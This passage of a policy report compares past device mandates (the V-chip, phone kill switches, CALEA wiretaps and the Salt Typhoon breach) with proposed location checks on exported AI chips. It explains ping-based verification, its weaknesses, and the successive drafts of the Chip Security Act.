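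Ignorance only partly explained why so few parents used the V-chip. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center gave about 110 families a television with a V-chip and followed them for a year. At the end, fewer than one in ten were using it to block programmes, and most had never tried. Parents had to find the right menu and work through several screens to program the chip, and many preferred to supervise their children in other ways.

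The V-chip also depended on ratings that its users couldn't check. In a 1998 content analysis for Kaiser, 79 per cent of programmes with violence did not carry the V label, so a parent who blocked only programmes marked V would have let most of the violent ones through. Broadcasters rated their own programmes and had a commercial reason to be lenient, because a stricter rating could drive away viewers and advertisers. News and most sport carried no rating.

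The mandate put the V-chip in nearly every home, but most parents never turned it on. This was a disappointing result for a national requirement, but not a worthless one, since 61 per cent of the parents in the 2004 survey who had used the V-chip called it very useful. People who didn't want it could ignore it, which may be why it provoked nothing like the revolt against the seat-belt interlock.

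The V-chip now covers less of what children watch. It reads ratings in television signals, while streaming services provide their own parental controls, which vary by service.

### Phone kill switches

Smartphones were expensive, easy to grab and easy to resell, so thefts rose quickly in the early 2010s. Consumer Reports estimated from surveys that thieves took 1.6 million phones from Americans in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013. Police and prosecutors asked the industry for a function, often called a kill switch, that would make a stolen phone useless.

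In May 2014, Minnesota passed the first state law requiring a kill switch in smartphones, and California followed in August. Both laws applied to smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state, but their requirements differed.

| | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|
| Where the function comes from | Preloaded, or available to download at no charge | In the phone at the time of sale |
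| What it must do | Provide anti-theft functionality, which the law does not define closely | Make the phone's essential features unusable to an unauthorised person |
| Resetting the phone | Not specified | The lock must survive a hard reset |
| Setup | Not specified | The phone must prompt the owner to turn the function on |

California defined a phone's essential features as calls, text messages and internet browsing, but emergency calls had to keep working on a locked phone. The law let owners decline the function or turn it off, and unlock the phone if they recovered it. Anyone who knowingly sold a non-compliant phone at retail faced a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Neither state required a particular technology, so phone and operating system makers chose their own.

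Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, almost two years before either law took effect. The lock links each iPhone to its owner's account on Apple's servers. A thief can erase the phone, but the phone must contact Apple during setup, and Apple will not activate it without the owner's password. Samsung added a similar lock to some phones in 2014, and Google built one into the version of Android released in early 2015.

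The best evidence that these locks deterred thieves comes from comparing Apple phones with Samsung phones in the same city. Prosecutors and police published figures comparing the six months after Apple introduced Activation Lock with the six months before.

| City | iPhone robberies or thefts | Samsung robberies or thefts |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Down 38% | Up 12% |
| London | Down 24% | Up 3% |

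A general fall in street crime would have affected both brands. The contrast suggests that thieves avoided the phones they could no longer sell, and perhaps took other phones instead. The officials who published the figures were campaigning for kill switches. Samsung's growing sales might explain part of the increase in thefts of its phones, but not the large fall in iPhone thefts.

It is hard to credit the state laws with the fall in phone thefts. Consumer Reports estimated that national thefts fell to 2.1 million in 2014, the year before manufacturers had to comply. In the first year of Activation Lock, iPhone thefts fell by 25 per cent in New York, which had no such law. The lock probably reduced theft, but no law requiring one had yet taken effect.

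The threat of legislation may still have mattered. New York's attorney general and San Francisco's district attorney began publicly pressing manufacturers in the first half of 2013. Apple announced Activation Lock that June, although it had presumably been developing the feature before the campaign. The effect on the rest of the industry seems clearer. The wireless trade association, CTIA, had opposed a kill switch, partly because hackers might use it to disable other people's phones. In April 2014, with bills pending in several states, CTIA announced that the main manufacturers and carriers had voluntarily committed to offer an anti-theft tool by July 2015.

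The most useful part of California's law was probably the prompt during setup, because an optional lock protects phones in general only if thieves expect most owners to have turned it on. Apple made its lock a default in 2014, after California's bill appeared, but the timing alone does not prove that the bill was the reason. Later theft figures cannot settle the question either, because manufacturers sold much the same phones everywhere, so there were no states without the control to compare with California and Minnesota.

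Thieves also adapted. Police recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in London in 2024, up from fewer than 30,000 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. By 2024 nearly every new smartphone had a lock, which made a stolen phone less valuable but not worthless. Many of the stolen phones went abroad, where buyers could break them up for parts or try to trick the owners into unlocking them.

### Networks built for wiretaps

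The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. Police had traditionally attached equipment to the pair of wires serving a suspect's phone. Mobile phones, call forwarding and digital switching made this harder, and the FBI told Congress that carriers had been unable to fully carry out dozens of court orders.

CALEA regulates carriers' equipment. It gives the police no new power to listen, and they still need a court order or other legal authority. A carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications, identify the numbers involved and deliver both to the police at another location. It must do this without alerting the customer or giving the police anyone else's calls.

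This mandate differs slightly from the others because the main duty falls on the carrier that runs the network rather than on the equipment manufacturer. Manufacturers must supply carriers with the necessary features at a reasonable price. In practice they build the features into network switches, so the effect is close to that of a device mandate.

The Act expressly denies the police the power to require or prohibit any particular design. Instead, it has a safe harbour, which works as follows:

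1. An industry association or standards body publishes technical requirements for interception.
2. A carrier that meets them counts as complying with the Act, even if the police would have preferred something else.
3. If the police or anyone else thinks the standard is deficient, they can ask the FCC to change it.
4. If there is no standard, the carrier must still have the required capability, but has no such protection.

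This let industry engineers choose the design first, but the police could appeal to a public agency, the FCC. The industry adopted its standard, J-STD-025, in 1997, and the FBI soon asked the FCC to require further functions. The FCC ordered several of them in 1999. The next year the D.C. Circuit struck down four because the FCC had not properly explained why the Act required them or considered their cost and effect on privacy. In 2002 the FCC explained its reasons more fully and ordered all four again. Carriers originally had until October 1998 to comply, but the FCC extended the main deadline to June 2000.

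Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers upgrade older equipment, but under the other mandates manufacturers had to absorb the cost or pass it on to buyers.

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary telephones. The D.C. Circuit upheld the extension by two votes to one in 2006. Judge Harry Edwards, who had struck down the broadcast flag a year earlier, dissented on broadband because CALEA exempts "information services". The FCC won because CALEA's own definition of a telecommunications carrier includes services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service, whereas no comparable statute had supported the broadcast flag.

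CALEA seems to have given the police the access they wanted to conventional phone calls, though nobody has measured how many investigations would have failed without it. It has a large gap for encrypted messages, because a carrier has to decrypt them only if it supplied the encryption and can undo it, and many messaging apps are outside the Act.

### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American telephone companies and might have reached their wiretap systems. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. Press reports about the hack went further than the government's official statements.

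On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed intrusions at several companies. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine affected companies.

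The third finding, that the hackers obtained information connected with court-ordered surveillance, is the important one for CALEA. This information could show a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching, even without any recordings of calls. But the statement does not say that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls.

In August 2025, American agencies and their partners in a dozen other countries published technical advice about the wider hacking campaign. They said the hackers had succeeded mainly by exploiting known flaws, often with fixes already available, in routers and other network equipment. That suggests the hackers got in through ordinary poor security. Even without CALEA, carriers would also have had to keep some records of court orders.

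CALEA may still have made the Salt Typhoon intrusion more damaging, because spies would want to use a network's ability to isolate any customer's calls and send them elsewhere. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated the interception functions in Vodafone's switches and tapped more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The Greek case shows that such functions can be turned against the people they are supposed to protect. The public evidence on Salt Typhoon comes close to showing this but does not. Critics of mandatory controls on AI chips raise a similar worry.

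CALEA requires carriers to ensure that interception on their premises happens only with legal authority and when an employee is involved. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that this requirement also obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November under a new chairman, who argued that it misread the Act and that carriers had voluntarily agreed to improve their security. Meanwhile, CISA had advised likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which makes their messages unreadable both to the hackers and through a CALEA wiretap.

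### Who wanted each control

A person holding a device can often defeat its control, so it matters whether that person wanted the control.

| Control | Who wanted it | Whom it restricts | Can the owner leave it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Federal safety agency | Driver | No, but many disabled it |
| Impaired-driving detection | Congress and road-safety groups | Driver | Not settled |
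| V-chip | Congress, on behalf of parents | Children | Yes |
| Phone lock | Owners, police and prosecutors | Thieves | Yes |
| Wiretap capability | Police | People under surveillance | No |

The interlock stopped a car from working for its owner, whereas the phone lock stops a phone from working for a thief. Within a year, a third of owners had a car whose interlock had been defeated. Phone owners have little reason to defeat the lock, and they help it work by keeping their passwords secret. General Motors' fleet interlock is like the phone lock because the employer who buys it wants the restriction and the driver doesn't own the vehicle.

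Owners may not use a control even if they approve of it, as the V-chip shows. It was meant to help parents, but they had to find it, program it and trust the ratings. Phone locks reached far more people once manufacturers turned them on during setup. A default takes almost no effort from the owner, but it would not have helped the seat-belt interlock, which was always on.

Copyright controls are closer to the interlock because they restrict the owner for a third party's benefit, and they don't give the owner the interlock's safety benefit. An impaired-driving detector would fall somewhere in between. Most drivers want drunk people off the road, and a sober driver would hardly notice a detector that worked perfectly, so its acceptance will depend heavily on how often it gives false alarms.

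Wiretap capability avoids the problem of owners who want to disable a control, because the equipment is in the carrier's switches, where suspects can't reach it. Carriers have no strong reason to disable a function that the law requires and that they seldom have to use. But they also have no strong commercial reason to guard it well. Customers can't see how secure it is, so they can't choose a carrier on that basis, and most of the harm from a breach falls on the police and the people whose calls the intruders access.

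## How AI chip location checks work and what the Chip Security Act would require

A smuggled AI chip is in the hands of the smuggler or the smuggler's customer, whereas wiretap equipment is in a telephone company's switches. A control on the chip therefore has to work against someone who can take the machine apart.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. Smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips in countries where the sale is lawful and reselling them into China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they smuggled more than 450,000 advanced chips this way in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

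The estimate is very uncertain because an unknown share of smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Two research groups, Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling is hidden. The true total would be twice the known amount in the first case and ten times in the second.

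The supply chain for these chips makes diversion easier. American companies design most of them but have them made abroad, so American officials have fewer chances to inspect shipments. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these companies could divert it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, uses trade records, intelligence reports, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers to look for diversion. These methods catch smugglers but give BIS little routine information about where chips are after export. A location check would give BIS a list of chips that are not where they should be. Feldgoise expects this to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, though he says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

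### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and people can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank paper, puts the cost of faking them at about $200.

Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A typical check works like this:

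1. The chip contains a secret key that it uses to sign messages. The organisation running the checks has a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and verifies the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare a signed reply in advance.
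5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the messages could have travelled.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their distance limits.

Step 5 converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its message, the signals travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In general, the greatest possible distance is *vt*/2, where *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

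In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose its owner has declared that it is in Kuala Lumpur, and that a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds and one in Bangkok receives a reply in 14. The chip is then within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and 1,400 kilometres of Bangkok. The table applies these limits to five cities, using approximate distances.

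| Possible location | Distance from Singapore | Distance from Bangkok | Could the chip be there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| Medan, Indonesia | 600 km | 1,100 km | Yes |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 2,300 km | No, too far from Bangkok |
| Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | 1,100 km | 700 km | No, too far from Singapore |
| Sanya, China | 2,000 km | 1,100 km | No, too far from Singapore |

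The two replies show that the chip isn't in China, which is what an export control official most needs to know. The Bangkok reply alone would not have shown this, because Sanya, on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, is within 1,400 kilometres of Bangkok. The two replies can't show whether the chip is in Malaysia or across the strait in Indonesia.

Finding a chip anywhere in the world is hard, and the IAPS paper leaves several parts of that problem unsolved. Showing only that a chip is outside a restricted country is easier, and IAPS thought software to do this was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It put the precision of timing methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS in most cases.

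Low precision matters more near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign the message, to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. A system serving northern Vietnam would therefore need landmarks very close to the data centres it checked.

### Why delay can't bring a chip closer

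Anyone who controls a chip's internet connection can make the chip look farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but they can't make it look nearer, because signals can't travel faster than light.

This is useful because a smuggler needs the chip to look nearer to the landmark than it is. Suppose the chip declared in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Even over a straight fibre, its reply would reach the Singapore landmark at least 26 milliseconds after the landmark sent its request. The smuggler can't reduce that to 10 milliseconds, and adding delay would only widen the area in which the chip might be.

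Putting a second computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in the chip's place would not help either, as long as the key stays inside the chip. The second computer could receive the random number quickly, but it would have to send it to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it.

Honest owners can still fail the check because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and may wait in queues. If a reply from Kuala Lumpur takes 100 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 10,000 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes all of China. The slow reply isn't evidence that the chip has moved, but it can't rule that out, so the operator would have to try again or use a closer landmark.

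The system should use each reply time only as an upper limit on the chip's distance. If it treated a slow reply as evidence that the chip was far away, an owner could delay some replies to shift the chip's apparent position.

The distance limit also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio signals in air travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, about 50% faster than light in ordinary fibre. A cautious operator would use the radio speed. The limit for a 10-millisecond reply would then be 1,500 kilometres, and Sanya would still be too far from Singapore.

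An operator could narrow the area where a chip might be by assuming that signals travel slower than light in fibre, as ordinary internet traffic does. IAPS warns that an adversary could exploit this assumption by using dark fibre, meaning private cable without the usual congestion and detours. The chip's replies would then arrive faster than the system expected, and the chip would look closer than it was. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre avoids this problem but gives a less precise location.

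### What a timely reply can't prove

A good reply shows only that something with the chip's key is near the landmark. If someone extracts the key from the chip, they can put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which will pass every check while the chip runs in China. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests, so it is not yet clear how well it would distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

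A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The landmarks would then get no reply, so BIS would know that something may be wrong but not where the chip is. A power cut or a broken server would have the same result. The system therefore needs a record of which chips should respond, and someone has to investigate the ones that don't.

IAPS favours a central registry of this kind, listing each chip's identity, buyer and declared location. It argues that a registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most adversaries other than governments. That is a large exception if the Chinese government is willing to help the buyers. A registry would also let officials notice when a chip's usual reply time suddenly changed, although switching internet providers might cause the same change.

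A ping also checks a chip's location only at that moment, so a landmark has to repeat the check to detect that the chip has left. And it doesn't show who is using the chip. The result would be the same if a Chinese company were renting the computing power from a data centre in Malaysia.

Engineers have demonstrated the basic technique on Nvidia's H100 chips, and advanced chips can already prove their identity to a remote computer, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, but that estimate now looks too low given what CSET found.

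### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared the main ways to check a chip's location, across five categories. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The table divides the fifth category, geolocation, into its three types.

| Method | How it works | Qualifies? |
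|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware for inspection | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's equipment | No |
| Geolocation by satellite | The chip's equipment reports a GPS position | No |
| Geolocation by network | The networks a chip connects to suggest its position | No |
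| Geolocation by ping | Landmarks time the chip's replies | Yes |

All the methods that failed were too insecure, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Security is a sensible test to emphasise because a smuggler will try to deceive whoever is checking. Many of these methods would be good enough for a company that had only lost track of its equipment.

CSET then compared the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and a ping system. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Pings detected at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

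So CSET's ranking holds under more than one set of assumptions. It also fits the way costs grow, since visiting twice as many data centres takes roughly twice as many inspectors, while a landmark can ping extra chips at very little cost. CSET expects the advantage of pings to increase as companies install more chips.

The simulation is less useful for judging whether a ping system is worth having at all. Nobody has tested one on a large scale against real smugglers, so the detection rates came from a model. A method can also cost less than inspections and still miss most smuggled chips. CSET concluded that location checks would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that they had significant shortcomings to which policymakers had paid too little attention.

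CSET prefers a system that uses both methods. Pings would check chips routinely and cheaply, and inspectors would visit when a chip's replies were missing or suspicious. Inspectors can find out things that a ping can't, such as whether an unresponsive chip is broken or gone.

The researchers also recommended making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be and for reporting when it isn't there. This could be BIS, the chip's designer or an independent body. Otherwise the duty might pass to each new owner, and an owner who diverted a chip would be expected to report it. CSET wanted an independent body certified by BIS to run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

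CSET recommended that BIS first let companies use any method that met the four criteria, rather than require pings immediately, and then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular method. Congress has taken a similar approach in the Chip Security Act, although the act's list of acceptable methods is looser than CSET's.

### The bill of May 2025

Senators introduced their version of the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, according to the U.S. Congress, and the House version followed a week later. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version, with three other Republicans and four Democrats as cosponsors.

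The bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that advanced chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before anyone exported them, re-exported them from one foreign country to another, or transferred them within a foreign country. It defined a chip security mechanism broadly, as any software, firmware (the built-in software that operates a piece of hardware), hardware or physical security mechanism. The bill left the choice of technology open, but it was still a device mandate because a product needed a mechanism for verifying location before it could be exported.

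The bill defined the covered devices by the classification numbers that Commerce already assigns to controlled exports. The main ones were 3A090, for the most powerful AI chips, and 4A090, for computers containing them. The bill also covered later or substantially similar classifications, so that renumbering the list would not accidentally end the mandate.

Companies with export licences would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to.

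The bill would also require Commerce to assess, within a year, what further controls chips should contain. The assessment would include ways to verify what work a chip is doing and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. If the Secretary found any of these mechanisms appropriate, the Secretary would have to require them within two years of completing the assessment.

The bill's sponsors suggested that better checks could also benefit exporters by letting the government relax other controls, with faster approval and larger shipments for more countries. The Commerce Department would have had to send Congress recommendations on relaxing those controls each year.

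### What the committee changed

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a substitute, or complete replacement text, for the Chip Security Act (U.S. Congress records). Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

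The most important change was to the basic duty. In the passages that Rehman quotes, the substitute requires only a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, so the chip no longer needs any added feature. Periodic audits count, so in-person inspections could satisfy the law without any control on the chip. A draft that the U.S. House of Representatives posted in 2025 already listed such audits.

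Whether the substitute is still a device mandate depends on how Commerce implements it. If Commerce requires pings, a company can't export a chip without the software to respond to them. If it accepts audits, the company has to arrange inspections but can export the same chip as before.

The table shows how the main provisions changed. It includes a further draft that Huizenga submitted in June 2026.

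| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Chip must have location verification | Some mechanism must allow reliable checks for diversion | Same as March |
| Limit on that duty | Techniques feasible at enactment | Same, and only as far as practicable | Same as May, and only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
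| Rule on reporting problems | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Commerce may choose to include one |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Under the 2025 bill, stronger mechanisms would have become compulsory within about three years of enactment, if Commerce thought them appropriate. The substitute's later deadlines could together extend this to four years, and Commerce could decide never to require the mechanisms. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman assumes that pressure from industry lengthened them, which fits with Huizenga's comment about industry feedback.

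In one respect, the March version was stricter than the original 2025 bill. Suppose an exporter sends 8,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, and 40 of them stop answering pings. Under the 2025 bill, the exporter would have to report them only if it had credible information that they had moved or that someone had tampered with them. It could plausibly argue that a failure to respond is not enough. The March version required a report if the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The exporter would have to report the 40 chips even if nobody knew what had happened to them. This rule suits a ping system much better, because when a smuggler disconnects a chip, the exporter can see that it has stopped responding but not where it has gone.

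The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the substitute would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra BIS employees. That figure excludes what companies would spend on location checks. The Office did not count the checks as a mandate on business. Exporters already need a licence and have no right to receive one, so the federal law on estimating such costs does not treat a new licence condition as a new mandate. The only mandate the Office counted was the duty of companies without licences to give Commerce information, which it expected to cost less than the law's threshold of $214 million a year.

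### The June 2026 draft

Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. He had drafted a similar amendment the year before (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). The new 24-page text, dated 28 June, is more cautious than the earlier versions (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

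Commerce would begin by studying the options. It would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to finalize them. The basic duty would apply only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations", so Commerce would not have to require much if it reported that few mechanisms were ready.

The draft lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
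- Periodic statements from a company based in the United States, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for.
- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware.
- Any other mechanism or combination that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

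The second option would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. The Commerce Department must first determine that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during their repair and disposal. A company's statement about its own equipment is weaker evidence than an outside check, but a large American firm is easier to punish for lying than a small foreign reseller.

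Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept statements from an American cloud company in Europe but require pings from a new reseller in South-East Asia. This would concentrate the burden where diversion is most likely, but it would also give smugglers a reason to buy from whichever group had the weakest checks.

The draft covers only products that companies design or market for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. Commerce must keep the definition up to date, and it can also include functionally equivalent products. The Audio Home Recording Act gave Commerce no power to update that law's definition of a recorder.

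Several provisions limit how far the mandate goes. Under a list of rules on interpretation, the draft does not direct Commerce to require any of the following:

- A mechanism that might hinder what the chip can do, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a set area.
- A mechanism that meaningfully weakens the chip's cybersecurity.
- A location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.
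- Checks on chips inside the United States.

The draft does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one either. It also leaves Commerce's other export powers untouched. However, it drops the 2025 bill's instructions to study how to verify a chip's work and how to alter illegally acquired chips, so Congress has moved away from those ideas. The location check would report a problem but would not stop the chip from working.

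Responsibility for the mechanisms would fall on designers such as Nvidia and on the firms that sell and export the products, not on companies that only manufacture chips for others. Commerce could demand information from anyone in the supply chain. It could also keep a record of each chip's location and user, but would not have to. It seems strange to make the record optional, because a location check is of little use unless someone has recorded where the chip should be.

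Commerce could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would have to show that there were enough foreign chips without such controls to cause a problem, and that its existing powers had not solved it. It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The other mandates in copyright and consumer law had no similar exception for cases where the rule helped foreign rivals.

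Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and wilful violators can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The draft also applies that Act's procedures, which exempt most export decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court. A company that objected to a location rule would therefore have fewer legal options than the libraries had against the broadcast flag.

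### Progress by early December 2026

Submitting the amendment did not guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may consider. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported. In November senators were still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in their version of the bill, according to Newsroom America.

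Rehman wrote on 18 November that the final defence text was due in December. The Senate Banking chair first signalled support only on 3 December, so negotiators had evidently not decided by then whether to include the Act. If they include it and the defence bill becomes law in December, a one-year deadline would give Commerce until December 2027 to require the first checks. The final wording will also determine whether exporters must report chips that stop responding. The March text required such reports, while the June draft left the decision to Commerce.

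## The dispute over mandating location checks on chips

If Congress leaves the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, the Commerce Department may still be able to require location checks under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and to require licences where needed. Commerce can attach conditions to a licence and can suspend or revoke it, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *§4813 Additional authorities*. It can also "undertake any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, unless another law prohibits it, according to the text reproduced by LegalFix.

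### What Commerce could require without a new law

BIS already sets demanding conditions. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for certain advanced chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that an exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half the number of a given chip that it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also ensure that nobody uses the chips for military or intelligence purposes. Descartes, which sells trade-compliance software, adds that the conditions include testing by an independent third party in the United States.

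Other export rules deal with security at the buyer's site. To export a high-performance computer to certain countries, a company must submit a security plan signed by the user, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* gives data centres easier access to controlled chips if they adopt specified security measures.

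A licence condition requiring the buyer to let someone check where the chips are would fit easily among these rules, and is arguably closer to the purpose of export control than a limit based on American sales. BIS would also be in a stronger legal position than the FCC was with the broadcast flag. The FCC lost because its statute covered receivers only while they were receiving a transmission, whereas the 2018 Act expressly covers what happens to goods after they arrive abroad.

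BIS could also use incentives to encourage location checks. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposed that BIS allow exports of chips beyond a basic limit if those chips had a "High Security" certification. Location verification is one of the features it suggests for earning the certification.

A licence condition, though, applies only to sales that need a licence. To cover sales in countries where smugglers can buy chips lawfully, BIS would have to extend its licence requirements or write a general rule for all exports, perhaps relying on its power to take "any other action". After *Loper Bright*, BIS could not count on a court to defer to its reading of those words.

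BIS has also been reluctant to act. In March 2024 its head, Alan Estevez, said there was "no technological silver bullet" and that BIS would not try to require location tracking until someone showed it was workable, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable but only called for the government to explore the idea, as Transformer reported.

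An express statute would replace this discretion with a duty. Under the March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, the Secretary "shall require" a mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports, whether or not the sale needs a licence. A later administration could not drop the requirement by changing its licensing policy. The June draft would weaken this advantage, because it lets Commerce's own recommendations limit what Commerce must require.

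### Exports and sales at home

The 2018 Act controls goods that leave the United States or move around abroad. An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Ohio exports nothing, so BIS could not use the Act to make it verify the chips' location. SCMS and the Macrovision requirement applied to ordinary sales to Americans, and a similar rule for AI chips would need a different law.

A rule for exports could still affect chips sold in the United States. A chip designer might find it simpler to put the same firmware in every chip, so chips sold domestically could also respond to location pings, though their owners would have no duty to respond.

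Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a bill next year that would go further, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The bill would require licences to operate advanced chips and a check for a valid licence before a chip could connect. Depending on its wording, it could regulate American chip owners as well as foreign ones.

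### Whether the checks are feasible

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a comprehensive technical review before Congress legislated. The SIA, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

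According to Foster, Nvidia's attitude was different in private. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed the interview and noted that this went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Foster said Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

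The story therefore depends on one supporter of the bill, Foster. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that he worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips, so he is at least well qualified to follow a technical discussion. His account also fits Nvidia's public statements. AI Frontiers reported that by May 2025 the company had acknowledged that it could feasibly develop a system for sending "limited telemetry", including location.

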